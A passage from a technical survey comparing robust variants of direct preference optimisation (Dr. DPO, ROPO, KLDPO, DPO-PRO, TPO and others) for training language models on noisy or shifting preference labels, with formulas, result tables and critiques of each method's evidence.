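The second coefficient, β′, therefore affects the path of training more than its eventual optimum, at least when β′ is above 1. But a short run with one label per pair may never get near that optimum, so the path can matter a great deal. When Wu and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels on HH and trained with β = 0.1, the DPO model ended at a KL divergence of 8.32 from the reference policy. The Dr. DPO model ended closer to it, at 7.96, so its better results did not come from moving further away. Dr. DPO with β′ = 1 also improved on DPO at every β they tried on HH, which would be surprising if β′ were only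 another way to lower β.

**How much data a low β′ needs.** Wu and colleagues also prove a bound that compares Dr. DPO's loss on N pairs with the model's fit under an ideal reweighting, one that picks out the correct rankings. The error term in the bound is proportional to

√N × e^(c/β′) / (N − 1 + e^(c/β′))

where c is the range of log σ(z) across the pairs. It shrinks with more data only once N is well above e^(c/β′). If c = 5, that threshold is about 150 pairs at β′ = 1 and 22,000 at β′ = 0.5. At β′ = 0.1 it is about 5 × 10²¹, more than any dataset could hold. The reason is that a low β′ concentrates the loss on a few pairs, so the result depends heavily on which pairs happen to be in the sample.

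The trend is more useful than the guarantee, because the proof puts an upper limit on the log-likelihood under the ideal reweighting, and training is meant to raise that log-likelihood. A low Dr. DPO loss therefore does not ensure that the model fits the correct labels well.

**Choosing β′.** On HH, Wu and colleagues varied β′ at several flip rates and measured the share of test pairs on which the model favoured the answer labelled as better. The best β′ fell as the flip rate rose. This agrees with the theory, in which noisier data require a larger ball and therefore a smaller β′. They still recommend β′ = 1 as a default and note that other tasks may need a search. Their measure depends only on the sign of h, so the experiment cannot show whether a low β′ exaggerated the strength of the preferences.

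The effect of Dr. DPO also depends on batch size. If a batch contains a single pair, that pair's factor is always 1 and Dr. DPO is identical to DPO. Developers who split batches into small pieces to save memory may weaken the method without noticing, unless they compute the average over the whole batch.

Wu and colleagues also tested Dr. DPO on damaged text, masking or replacing 5% to 15% of the tokens in HH. It was more accurate than DPO in all six cases, but only by 0.4 to 1.8 percentage points.

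### ROPO: a similar weight and a filter

Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ROPO*, start from the gradient instead of the dataset. Their robust preference optimisation (ROPO) gives a pair the weight

4α/(1 + α)² × σ(−z) × [1 + ασ(z)]

where α is at least 1. The fraction in front keeps the largest possible weight at 1. This gradient belongs to the loss

4α/(1 + α)² × [−log σ(z) + α × σ(−z)]

The first term in the brackets is the DPO loss. The second, which Liang and colleagues call a regulariser, is α times the probability that the model assigns to the opposite label. This second term cannot exceed α, whereas the DPO loss has no upper limit.

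As α grows, the weight approaches 4σ(z)σ(−z). Dr. DPO's pull at β′ = 1 has exactly this shape, except that it divides by an average over the batch where ROPO multiplies by 4. The table compares the weights at β = 0.1:

| h | DPO | ROPO, α = 6 | ROPO, α = 14 | ROPO, α = 30 | 4σ(z)σ(−z) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| −20 | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
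| −50 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.03 |

The limiting shape is symmetric, so a correct label at h = 5 and a flipped one at h = −5 get equal weight, whereas under DPO the flipped label gets 1.6 times the weight of the correct one. For any finite α, ROPO gives every pair some weight. At the default α = 14, even the most strongly contradicted label keeps a weight of about 0.25.

Liang and colleagues tried α at 6, 14 and 30 and found little difference, though the smaller value did somewhat better on dialogue and the larger one on summarisation. They suggest that summarisation is the more objective task, so label noise affects its results more.

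**Which answer is better, but not by how much.** The theory behind ROPO concerns the second term alone. If a share q of the labels on a pair favours answer A, and the model gives A a preference of s, the average of σ(−z) over the labels is

q(1 − s) + (1 − q)s = q − (2q − 1)s

This is linear in s, so its minimum is at s = 1 if q is above one half and at s = 0 if q is below it. Random flips at a rate below one half don't change which answer has the majority, so they don't change the optimum. Liang and colleagues therefore call the term noise-tolerant.

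The price of this tolerance is that the term discards the strength of the preference. If 51% of annotators prefer A, the model should learn to prefer it with certainty, just as if 99% did. Liang and colleagues keep the DPO term partly because it gives softer preferences, which they think could help to avoid discrimination against minorities. The table shows what each loss would learn from unlimited labels, 20% of them flipped:

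| Loss | When 90% of annotators prefer A | When 60% prefer A |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74% | 56% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 2 | 89% | 62% |
| Dr. DPO, β′ = 1 | 100% | 100% |
| ROPO, α = 14 | 97% | 81% |
| ROPO's second term alone | 100% | 100% |

Dr. DPO with β′ = 2 comes close to the true preferences here, but only because it has the same optimum as DPO with half the β, which happens to suit this flip rate. On clean labels it would turn a 90% preference into nearly 99%. ROPO is less sensitive to the flips, since it would learn 99% and 88% from clean labels, but it exaggerates close preferences with or without flips.

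ROPO also removes pairs. Liang and colleagues give each pair a weight between 0 and 1, require the weights to add up to a fixed share of the dataset, and choose the weights and the model together to minimise the weighted loss. The best weights are 1 for the pairs with the lowest losses and 0 for the rest. ROPO therefore alternates between two steps. It trains on the pairs it has kept, then ranks the pairs by loss and drops those with the highest losses. Neither step can raise the weighted loss, so it converges, though not necessarily to the lowest possible value.

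The share of pairs to drop is another setting to choose. Liang and colleagues tried 10%, 20% and 30%, and recommend 20%. They acknowledge that a fixed share may remove too many pairs from one dataset and too few from another.

They also argue that ROPO's loss separates correct labels from incorrect ones better than DPO's. Suppose annotators prefer the better answer 60% of the time and 30% of labels are flipped. By their calculation, a model trained with DPO must be within 4 percentage points of its optimum to guarantee a lower loss on correctly labelled pairs than on mislabelled ones. With ROPO's second term, being within 50 points is enough.

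These distances are measured from different optima, so comparing them is less informative than it looks. ROPO's second term has its optimum at 0 or 1, so being within 50 points of it only means ranking the two answers correctly. Both losses also fall steadily as z rises, so they would rank the pairs identically and drop the same ones if applied to the same model. Any advantage must come from the model that each loss produces.

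High loss was a better sign of a flipped label under ROPO than under DPO when Liang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B on TL;DR with added flips. Of the 20% of pairs with the highest losses under ROPO, about 60% had flipped labels, compared with about 34% under DPO. Even so, about 40% of the pairs that ROPO would drop had their original labels.

To recover some of the lost prompts, ROPO samples three new answers from the model for each dropped pair. It pairs each new answer with each of the two original answers, always labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss to the dataset. This assumes that the original answer is better than the model's, an assumption that becomes less safe as the model improves. Choosing the lowest loss also favours the pair the model has least to learn from.

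In Liang and colleagues' own results, ROPO gains more from its changed loss than from filtering, although they call filtering its most effective part. With Mistral 7B and 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, changing the loss raised the win rate by 3.7 points over DPO. Filtering added another 1.7 points, and including the new pairs lowered the win rate by 0.4. Without added flips, the changed loss alone did 1.4 points worse than DPO.

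### A weight depends on what the model already believes

At the start of training, z is 0 for every pair, so Dr. DPO's factors are all 1, whatever the value of β′, and ROPO's weights are all equal. The first update therefore follows the labels as it would in DPO. Any later difference in weight between pairs comes from what the model has learned from those labels.

Giving doubtful pairs less weight may work well for random flips, because correct labels outnumber false ones and similar pairs support each other, so the model starts to favour the right answers before the weights begin to differ. It would work badly if the errors shared a pattern. If annotators had often favoured long answers over better short ones, the model could first learn to prefer length, and the weights would then discount the correct labels that contradict that preference.

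Other methods that judge labels by the model's margin, such as that of Cho and colleagues, face the same difficulty. Luo and colleagues start from a complete DPO fit, and their proof that the method finds the true preferences assumes that this fit already points in the right direction. They note that reversing every label and every reliability together would leave their objective unchanged, so the initial fit has to determine the direction of the preferences.

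Wang and colleagues show how training can reinforce a model's mistakes. They have a model answer each of a set of questions without known answers 32 times, then train it to favour answers that agree with the most common one. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model's most common answer was almost always wrong. During training, its answers increasingly agreed with each other while its accuracy fell to zero. Wang and colleagues' variant of Dr. DPO collapsed on this test, as did the three other methods they tried.

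Any weight based on z alone treats a correct but difficult pair the same as a mislabelled pair with the same z. Suppose most pairs in a dataset reward full answers, and a few correctly reward refusing a dangerous request. A model that first learned to answer everything would rank the answers above the refusals, so Dr. DPO would discount the refusal pairs when the model had most to learn from them. DPO deliberately emphasises such pairs. Sincere minority preferences can lose weight in the same way.

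ROPO's filter can permanently discard useful data along with the wrong labels. Liang and colleagues give the example of a prompt meant to reduce occupational discrimination, which the filter might drop because its answers are mislabelled. They use a resampling step to try to keep such prompts. Luo and colleagues add that ROPO can only discard a mislabelled pair, whereas a method that reverses the label could still learn from it.

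When β′ is below 1, discounting can even move the model away from the response that a majority of labels correctly favours. Suppose that 74% of the labels on a pair favour A, but the model favours B by a scaled margin of 2. At β′ = 0.5, the labels for A would pull with a relative force of 0.009 and the labels for B with 0.024, so the model would move further towards B. The labels for A would pull harder only if the model's margin for B were less than about 1. The default, β′ = 1, is the lowest value at which the majority of labels on a pair always has the stronger pull, though that pull may be weak.

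A fixed coefficient also discounts pairs more heavily as training continues. Luo and colleagues observe that margins grow as a policy sharpens, and that down-weighting pairs enlarges them further, so a fixed threshold flags more and more pairs. They therefore standardise the margins before computing the weights, as Cho and colleagues do. Neither Dr. DPO nor ROPO makes this adjustment. A β′ that slightly discounts a few pairs in the first few hundred steps may suppress many pairs later.

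### Capping the weights

A gentler approach limits the influence of suspicious pairs without driving it towards zero. Winsorized DPO (wDPO), from March 2026, is named after a statistical technique that pulls extreme values in to a cutoff instead of deleting them. According to *PORT*, wDPO applies this idea to outlying pairs by reweighting whole answers.

Capping DPO's gradient weights at 0.6, for example, would reduce the weight of a pair at h = −50 from 0.99 to 0.6 and that of a pair at h = −20 from 0.88 to 0.6. A pair at h = 0 would keep its usual weight of 0.5. The model could still learn from hard but correct pairs, but it could also learn from false labels. Under the weighting shape that Dr. DPO and ROPO share, a pair at h = −50 gets only 3% of the weight it had at the start of training.

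Another limitation of weighting whole answers is that the fault may lie in a few words. *PORT* proposes weights for individual tokens, because filters can discard an entire pair when only some of its tokens are corrupted.

### A separate β′ for each prompt

Dr. DPO uses one β′ for the whole dataset and compares all pairs in a batch with each other. Wang and colleagues argue that this ignores differences in how reliable the labels are from one prompt to another. They compute the weights separately among the pairs for each prompt and set

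β′ = 2 × the share of sampled answers that agree with the most common one

If 90% of the answers agree, β′ is 1.8 and the weights are fairly even. If only 30% agree, β′ is 0.6 and the pairs that the model already fits dominate. Agreement measures how much the majority answer would vary between samples, not whether it is right, as the failure on AIME shows.

With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, replacing this rule with a constant β′ of 2 lowered accuracy from 45.8% to 42.0% on AMC, a set of 83 competition problems, and from 73.3% to 72.3% on the larger MATH500. The size of this effect is hard to explain, because the method makes the current model the new reference policy before each round of updates, which returns z to 0 and all the factors to 1. β′ can therefore make a difference only in the few gradient steps before the next reset.

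### Learning the weights

The small network of Qu and colleagues, whose meta-reweighted DPO appeared in July 2026, gives each pair a weight of the form

σ(az + b)

and computes a and b from two numbers. One is the scaled margin z. The other is β times the sum of the two answers' log-ratios, which Qu and colleagues take as a sign of the pair's overall quality. The network can therefore treat two pairs with the same margin differently, which Dr. DPO and ROPO cannot do.

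Training alternates between updating the model and updating the network. The method first makes a trial update of the model using the current pair weights. It then measures how closely the model's preferences on the original prompts match its preferences on the back-translated ones. A pair gains weight if a step along its gradient would improve that match, and loses weight if the step would worsen it. Computing this exactly would require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation, so the method compares each pair's loss at two slightly shifted settings of the model's parameters.

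Qu and colleagues prove that ideal weights restore the clean optimum when the weights are adjusted against correct preferences. The proof does not cover weights adjusted against agreement between translations instead.

Fixing a at 1 and b at 0 gives every pair the weight σ(z), which is Dr. DPO's factor at β′ = 1 without the batch average. Qu and colleagues tested this fixed version on Llama-2 7B with 20%, 30% and 40% of labels flipped. On TL;DR, its win rates against DPO were within 0.7 points of Dr. DPO's at all three flip rates, as expected from two nearly identical rules.

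Learning the weights improved on the fixed version in five of six cases. On TL;DR, the gain was about 7 points at 20% flips, zero at 30% and about 12 points at 40%. On HH, it was between 2.5 and 10 points. Some of this improvement depends on a threshold, however. The method compares translations only when the model gives one answer a probability of at least 60%. On TL;DR with 20% flips, moving that threshold to 55% or 70% cut the win rate from 61.6% to 54.6% or 50.9% respectively, which eliminated the gain from learning.

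Qu and colleagues also report the average weights that the network gave to flipped and unflipped pairs:

| Flip rate | TL;DR, unflipped | TL;DR, flipped | HH, unflipped | HH, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| 30% | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| 40% | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The network separated the two groups best when the fewest labels were false. On HH with 40% of labels flipped, it barely separated them. Training the network on clean labels instead of translations did not help there, with a win rate of 39.0% compared with 40.6% for translations. Qu and colleagues suggest that a small clean set may not represent the full range of preferences well enough.

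## The view that training should guard against the worst case

Dr. DPO, ROPO and similar methods give more weight to pairs that the model already fits well. This makes sense if the badly fitted pairs are mislabelled, but a pair may also fit badly because it comes from a kind of prompt or user that is rare in the training data. If such prompts or users become common after release, a model that learned little from them will respond badly to them. Some researchers therefore give the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss.

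### Two opposite reweightings

With a KL ball around the observed data, ordinary distributionally robust optimisation reduces to minimising

λ × log E[exp(loss/λ)]

Here the loss is DPO's, and E is an average over pairs. The coefficient λ is smaller when the developer allows a larger distance. Dr. DPO's loss is the same expression with −β′ in place of λ, and this change of sign reverses the weights. The table applies both rules, with a coefficient of 1, to the two pairs from the Dr. DPO example, whose losses are 0.1 and 1.0:

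| Rule | Weight, loss 0.1 | Weight, loss 1.0 | Pull, loss 0.1 | Pull, loss 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Dr. DPO | 1.42 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Worst case | 0.58 | 1.42 | 0.06 | 0.90 |

Worst-case weighting swaps the weights 1.42 and 0.58, and the second pair then influences the model about 16 times as strongly as the first.

Dr. DPO's name does not match its effect because of a minus sign. Wu and colleagues' general definition of robust optimisation maximises the loss over nearby distributions, which finds the hardest data. Their Dr. DPO objective instead maximises the log-likelihood, which is minus the loss, so it finds the easiest data.

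*On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning* (Li, Beirami and colleagues, 2021) treats both rules as settings of one coefficient. A positive value raises the influence of badly fitted examples, which helps a model serve different groups fairly, while a negative value lowers their influence, which helps when some examples are corrupt. For preference data, worst-case weighting prepares a model for a change in the mix of prompts or users, and Dr. DPO's weighting protects it from false labels. A single coefficient of this kind cannot solve both problems at once.

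The two rules also differ in where training would end. With unlimited labels for each pair, the formula of Qu and colleagues for the best margin gives, under worst-case weighting,

z = log-odds × λ/(λ + 1)

Worst-case weighting acts like a higher β because the minority labels fit worse than the majority labels and so gain weight. DPO would reach the same margin h with a coefficient of β × (1 + 1/λ), whereas Dr. DPO acts like DPO with a lower β. In the earlier example, where flips reduced a 90% preference to 74%, setting λ = 1 halves the margin from 10.5 to 5.2, further from the clean optimum of 22. With only one label per pair, neither worst-case weighting nor DPO has a finite target.

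### Guarding against a change in the data

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, applied worst-case training to the whole distribution of prompts, answers and labels. They were concerned that preferences vary between regions and populations and change over time, while a training set is fixed. Their objective is to find the policy that minimises

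the largest average DPO loss under any distribution within distance ρ of the training distribution

They developed two versions, which measure distance differently. KLDPO uses the KL divergence, so it can only reweight pairs that are already in the dataset. In practice, it gives each pair a weight proportional to e^(loss/λ). Wasserstein DPO measures the cost of moving examples, so its set of distributions also includes altered versions of the training pairs. Searching that set directly is impractical. Xu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the DPO loss:

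ρ × √(average squared gradient of the loss with respect to the example)

This penalty is large when a slight change to an example would greatly change its loss. It approximates the worst case well when the dataset is large and the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs.

For log-linear policies, Xu and colleagues proved that the learned parameters approach the robust optimum at a rate of n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound takes 16 times as many pairs, compared with four times as many for ordinary DPO. They leave open whether a better proof could improve the rate. The bound for KLDPO also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the largest possible loss. These results describe how accurately the robust optimum can be estimated from a finite dataset, but they don't help a developer choose a radius that covers the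 changes real users will bring.

Xu and colleagues first trained GPT-2 on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the two sets of preferences matched, but its performance fell as they moved apart, while both robust versions remained stable. In a second test, they trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on pairs of objectives from the ArmoRM reward model. Both robust versions beat DPO on all five objectives used for evaluation, three of which were absent from training.

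The largest gains came on public benchmarks. With Llama 3.1 8B and λ = 0.01, KLDPO scored 75% on IFEval, a test of following instructions, compared with 62% for DPO, and 22% on MATH, compared with 3%. KLDPO did worse than DPO on MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning, scoring 36% compared with 44%.

However, the DPO baseline seems to have been weak. In *TPO*, Jian and Yang (2026) also trained Llama 3.1 8B with ordinary DPO on labels from ArmoRM, and their model scored 75% on IFEval, almost 20% on MATH and 38% on MuSR. The comparison is rough because the teams' training set-ups differed, but KLDPO has little advantage over this second baseline on that model.

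The setting λ = 0.01 is also extreme. If the losses of two pairs differ by 0.1, the harder pair gets about 22,000 times the weight of the other, so the hardest pair in a batch may almost entirely determine the update. By the formula for unlimited labels, KLDPO at this setting would have the same optimum as DPO with a coefficient 101 times as large, so some of the benefit may come from keeping the model close to its starting point. Scores for the models before preference training would help to test this, but the main results do not include them.

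*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) focuses on changes in the prompts and uses a simpler distance, total variation, which is the share of probability that must move to turn one distribution into another. In a batch of ten pairs with a radius of 0.2, the worst case removes the two easiest pairs and gives their weight to the hardest, which then has three times its original weight. Mandal and colleagues trained Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B on one collection of feedback and tested them on two others. Robust versions of DPO, reward modelling and reinforcement learning all improved results on the unfamiliar data, most clearly on reasoning.

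### Uncertainty about the labels alone

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that these methods guard against too much. Developers can observe the prompts and answers and collect more of them, but preferences remain uncertain because annotators disagree and judging models make mistakes. If the worst case can change the prompts and answers as well as the labels, training may focus on prompts that rarely occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, therefore keeps the prompts and answers fixed and considers the worst case only for the preference labels.

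DPO-PRO needs an estimate q of the probability that annotators prefer the first answer. The true probability p may differ from q as long as

(p − q)² ≤ ρ × q(1 − q)

This allows the most uncertainty when q is near one half. The worst p is the one that contradicts the model most strongly. Kim and colleagues show that training against it adds a penalty to the DPO loss, which, except where p would pass 0 or 1, equals

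√(ρq(1 − q)) × |z|

The penalty discourages the model from being confident where the preference is weak. A strong preference reduces the penalty, and a unanimous one removes it. The table compares the margins h that DPO and DPO-PRO would aim for when β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1:

| Estimated preference q | DPO | DPO-PRO |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 29.4 | 20.0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 7.2 |
| 65% | 6.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 0 |

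Preferences between 35% and 65% have no effect on the optimum, because their direction could be wrong within the allowed uncertainty.

DPO-PRO depends on graded labels. With a single label per pair, q is 0 or 1, the penalty vanishes, and DPO-PRO is identical to DPO. To get graded labels, Kim and colleagues suggest averaging several votes, querying a judging model repeatedly, or converting a reward model's scores into probabilities. They also suggest smoothing single labels slightly. If q = 0.9 for every pair and ρ = 0.1, DPO-PRO has a target of about 14, the same as cDPO with ε = 0.195.

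Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback with a Phi-3-mini model. They took preferences from a reward model and mixed them with the opposite preferences at flip rates of 30% and 60%. These are the shares of test prompts on which a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's chosen answer:

| Flip rate | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
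| 0% | 29.8% | 29.4% | 32.6% | 27.2% |
| 30% | 28.2% | 29.1% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| 60% | 21.8% | 21.4% | 22.0% | 24.1% |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO scored best on the reward model's measures at every flip rate, but DPO and Dr. DPO both beat it at 30%. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, Dr. DPO led at 0% and 30%, and DPO-PRO led only at 60%.

The result at 60% is a special case because most labels then favour the worse answer. Every recorded preference lies between 40% and 60%, where DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 has an optimal margin of zero. Its lead suggests that it learned less from misleading data, not that it recovered the true preferences.

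The second experiment used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that phones mothers with health advice. A language model had to turn instructions such as "prioritise young and low-income beneficiaries" into a formula for deciding whom health workers should call. A judging model compared the outcomes of each pair of candidate formulas ten times, which provided the graded labels. With no added noise, the fine-tuned Llama 3 8B won 55.0% of comparisons under DPO, 40.0% under Dr. DPO and 35.3% under DPO-PRO. With 30% of preferences flipped, the order reversed, and it won 45.0% under DPO, 54.8% under Dr. DPO and 63.9% under DPO-PRO.

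Guarding against the worst case may explain why DPO-PRO did worse on clean labels, but not why adding noise raised its win rate by almost 29 points. The dataset covered only 190 instructions, so chance differences between runs may explain much of this increase.

### TPO and a finite target

Jian and Yang's method, TPO, is designed for ordinary single labels. It guards against changes at three levels, each with its own radius:

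- At the group level, it gives more weight to groups of users or topics with high loss.
- At the prompt level, it alters the numerical representation of each prompt in the direction that raises the loss.
- At the label level, it supposes that up to a share ρ of the labels on each pair might be reversed.

The worst case at the label level changes the loss to

−log σ(z) + ρ × max(z, 0)

The second term is a margin penalty that applies only when the model agrees with the label. If ρ is between 0 and one half, the loss is lowest at z = log[(1 − ρ)/ρ], which is cDPO's target with ρ in place of ε. TPO's label-level loss equals the cDPO loss when z is positive and the DPO loss when z is negative. Reversing a label that the model already contradicts would lower the loss, so the worst case does not reverse it.

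As a result, TPO's label-level loss limits overconfidence without reducing the influence of flipped labels. In the earlier example, setting ρ = 0.1 gives the flipped label 2.2 times the weight of the correct one, slightly more than under cDPO.

Jian and Yang proved that TPO's parameters approach their robust optimum at a rate of about n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs in the smallest group. A single rare group can therefore determine how much data the guarantee requires.

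With a Qwen model of half a billion parameters, TPO was 2.3 to 2.8 percentage points more accurate than DPO on emotion preferences after changes to the mix of groups, the wording of prompts, the preferences, or all three. The label-level part of TPO contributed little. When only the preferences changed, that part alone improved on DPO by 0.4 points, compared with 2.1 for the prompt-level part alone.

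The same experiment included two earlier methods, Wasserstein DPO and Dr. DPO. Wasserstein DPO was more accurate than DPO in all four settings with the Qwen model, but less accurate in all four with a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Dr. DPO was less accurate than DPO in all eight cases, by up to 4 points. One would expect this, because Dr. DPO gives less weight to badly fitted pairs and the test data contain more of them.

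Jian and Yang also flipped training labels for the Llama model. When they flipped random pairs, rDPO did best, while TPO generally beat DPO and was competitive with Dr. DPO. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward gaps, Dr. DPO did well at low flip rates and TPO did best at high ones. Jian and Yang suggest the margin penalty helped by limiting overconfidence.

On public benchmarks, TPO's clearest gain was on IFEval, where Llama 3.1 8B scored 75.4% with DPO and 79.6% with TPO at ρ = 0.005. It scored 77.6% with ρ = 0, so about half of the gain did not require the margin penalty. At β = 0.1, ρ = 0.005 sets a target of h = 53, which many pairs may never reach in one pass through the data.

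*Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) covers online training, where the model produces new answers and a possibly faulty source labels them. It shows that the worst-case loss again equals the ordinary loss plus a penalty, with coefficient ρβ. The robust version had a slightly higher loss when the labels were ideal, but did better once the labels had moved about 23% of the way towards the worst case.

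### Rankings of several answers

Some datasets rank several answers to each prompt. The Plackett–Luce model extends the Bradley–Terry model to this case by treating a ranking as a series of choices, in which the annotator picks the best answer, then the best of those left, and so on. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, add label uncertainty to it. Their loss is

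(1 − ρ) × loss(recorded ranking) + ρ × loss(worst ranking)

The method finds the worst ranking by sorting the model's scores, because Wu, Qian and colleagues proved that this ranking always runs from the lowest-scoring answer to the highest. It therefore does not need to check every possible ranking, of which there are 24 for four answers and more than three million for ten. With two answers, the loss is the same as TPO's label-level loss.

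The researchers tested the method on UltraFeedback, which has four answers per prompt, by corrupting the training rankings. They either swapped the two neighbouring answers with the closest scores or moved a lower-ranked answer to the top. They then measured agreement with clean rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no relation. When every training ranking had a false top answer, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.146 with the robust method at ρ = 0.05 and 0.103 with the ordinary listwise loss. When the training rankings were clean, the robust method scored 0.347, slightly below the ordinary loss at 0.362.

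They also tested online training, where a reward model ranked answers from the model being trained. Increasing the number of answers from two to four did not help by itself. GPT-4 preferred the 8-billion-parameter model's answer to the dataset's chosen answer 25.0% of the time with two answers and 23.8% with four. Allowing for errors by the reward model, with ρ = 0.05, raised these figures to 27.7% and 28.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from this allowance, and little from the longer lists.

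### Pessimism about each answer's reward

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, apply caution to individual answers instead of pairs. They suppose that each answer's true reward lies within κ of its estimated reward r, where κ is larger for answers with less evidence. The worst case subtracts κ from each estimate, so the best policy becomes

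π_ref × e^((r − κ)/β), divided by a constant

This is DPO's optimal policy with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(−κ/β) and then rescaled, so developers can adjust an existing DPO model without retraining it. A lower β strengthens the penalty. With κ = 0.2, the factor falls from 0.67 at β = 0.5 to 0.14 at β = 0.1.

Ahmed and colleagues set κ by treating the answers to a prompt as points in a network, where the strength of the link between two answers is the number of times they have been compared. An answer with weak links gets a large κ. If annotators have compared A with B 100 times and A with C once, the κ for C is about twice that for A or B.

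The penalty measures how much evidence there is, regardless of whether it is correct, so a hundred false labels on one pair would make κ small. If a prompt has only one pair of answers, both answers get the same κ, which cancels in the comparison. The method is therefore of little use on the usual preference dataset, which has one pair per prompt.

In a simulated grid with safe and risky actions, the robust policy earned 6.9% more reward than DPO and broke 73% fewer constraints. The language-model test was much less informative. Ahmed and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on HH using a score for ambiguous prompts instead of the κ from their theory. Accuracy stayed at 58%, with a confidence interval from 48% to 67%. The average gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers grew from 21.97 to 23.05, even though pessimism should make a model less confident.

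### When the hardest pairs are the wrong ones

Like any weighting based on z alone, worst-case weighting cannot distinguish a rare or difficult pair from a mislabelled one, so it amplifies false labels. With λ = 1, a flipped label produces a gradient 2.7 times as large as a correct one at a margin of 5 and 55 times as large at a margin of 20, well above the ratios under DPO. The problem therefore grows as the model gets better at recognising the right answer.

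Evidence of this came from other kinds of machine learning before robust versions of DPO existed. *DORO* (2021) reports that worst-case training gave poor and unstable accuracy on real data. It became accurate and stable after the researchers removed the examples with the highest loss under ordinary training. When they added outliers to the cleaned data, the instability returned. The training loss fell steadily throughout, so the optimiser did not cause the instability. *Contextures* (2025) describes a version of this test that added false labels to COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants.

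Wu, Qian and colleagues provide a more direct test, because they also trained KLDPO and the total-variation method of Mandal and colleagues on their corrupted rankings. With the 8-billion-parameter model, these were the rank correlations:

| Training rankings | DPO | KLDPO | Total-variation DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.316 | 0.331 | 0.338 |
| Close pair swapped in 40% | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.319 |
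| False top answer in 40% | 0.302 | 0.296 | 0.282 |
| False top answer in all | 0.039 | −0.016 | −0.056 |

Both worst-case methods beat DPO when the errors were confined to near-ties, but scored below it when the errors were severe. The pattern was less clear for the smaller model, which had 0.6 billion parameters, though both methods again scored below DPO when the errors were most severe.

A method that guards against the worst case only in the labels can still be too cautious. When Wu, Qian and colleagues doubled ρ to 0.10 in their method, the larger model did worse than with the ordinary listwise loss in all five conditions they report. DPO-PRO with ρ = 0.1 also did worse than DPO on clean UltraFeedback preferences, as scored by both the reward model and the judge. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists reduced average usefulness and systematically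 wrong labels among the limitations of robust DPO.

*DORO* proposes a compromise that sets aside a share of the highest-loss examples as probable outliers and applies worst-case weighting to the rest. This method was more accurate and more stable than plain worst-case training on the original data. On preference pairs, it would have the same problem as ROPO's filter, because the discarded pairs could include correct labels from the rare users whom worst-case training is supposed to protect.

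## Whether β should rise or fall as the data get noisier

Published advice conflicts on whether to raise or lower β when preference data are noisy. In the Dr. DPO paper, Wu and colleagues conclude that a smaller β makes DPO more stable when data are unreliable. Hiss, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026), in *Learning from Saturated Data*, had to raise β to 2, twenty times the usual value, before DPO improved their model at all, and they think noisy pairs were the likely reason.

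Raising and lowering β can both be right, depending on what is noisy. If the fine-tuning data are poor but the labels are sound, a lower β worked better in Wu and colleagues' experiments, because it lets the model move away from a bad reference policy. If some labels are false, the best direction depends on how many labels bear on each preference.

### When labels are plentiful

With unlimited labels for each pair, DPO's margin h is the log-odds of the recorded preference divided by β. Random flips therefore shrink the margin, just as a larger β would on clean labels. The equivalent increase in β is

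log-odds of the true preference / log-odds of the recorded preference

In the earlier example, where 20% flips reduced a 90% preference for answer A to 74%, the factor is 2.20/1.05, or about 2.1. DPO with β = 0.1 on the flipped labels therefore learns the same margin as DPO with β = 0.21 on clean ones. The factor varies with the flip rate and with the strength of the preference:

| Flip rate ε | 60% prefer A | 90% prefer A | 99% prefer A |
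|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 6.8 | 11.6 |

The factor approaches 1/(1 − 2ε) for pairs close to an even split and grows without limit as the true preference approaches 100%. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) proves the limiting case for reward models, in which everyone prefers A but a model fitted to flipped labels learns a preference of 1 − ε for A. With ε = 0.2 and β = 0.1, this caps DPO's margin at 13.9, whereas clean labels would set no cap. Random flips in a large dataset therefore act like the label smoothing in cDPO.

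A developer who was satisfied with β = 0.1 on clean data should therefore lower it as flips increase. Raising it would further shrink margins that the flips have already shrunk. But no single β gives every pair the correct margin. A β of 0.048 is right for the 90% pair, but it gives the 60% pair a margin of 5.0 instead of 4.1 and the 99% pair 28 instead of 46.

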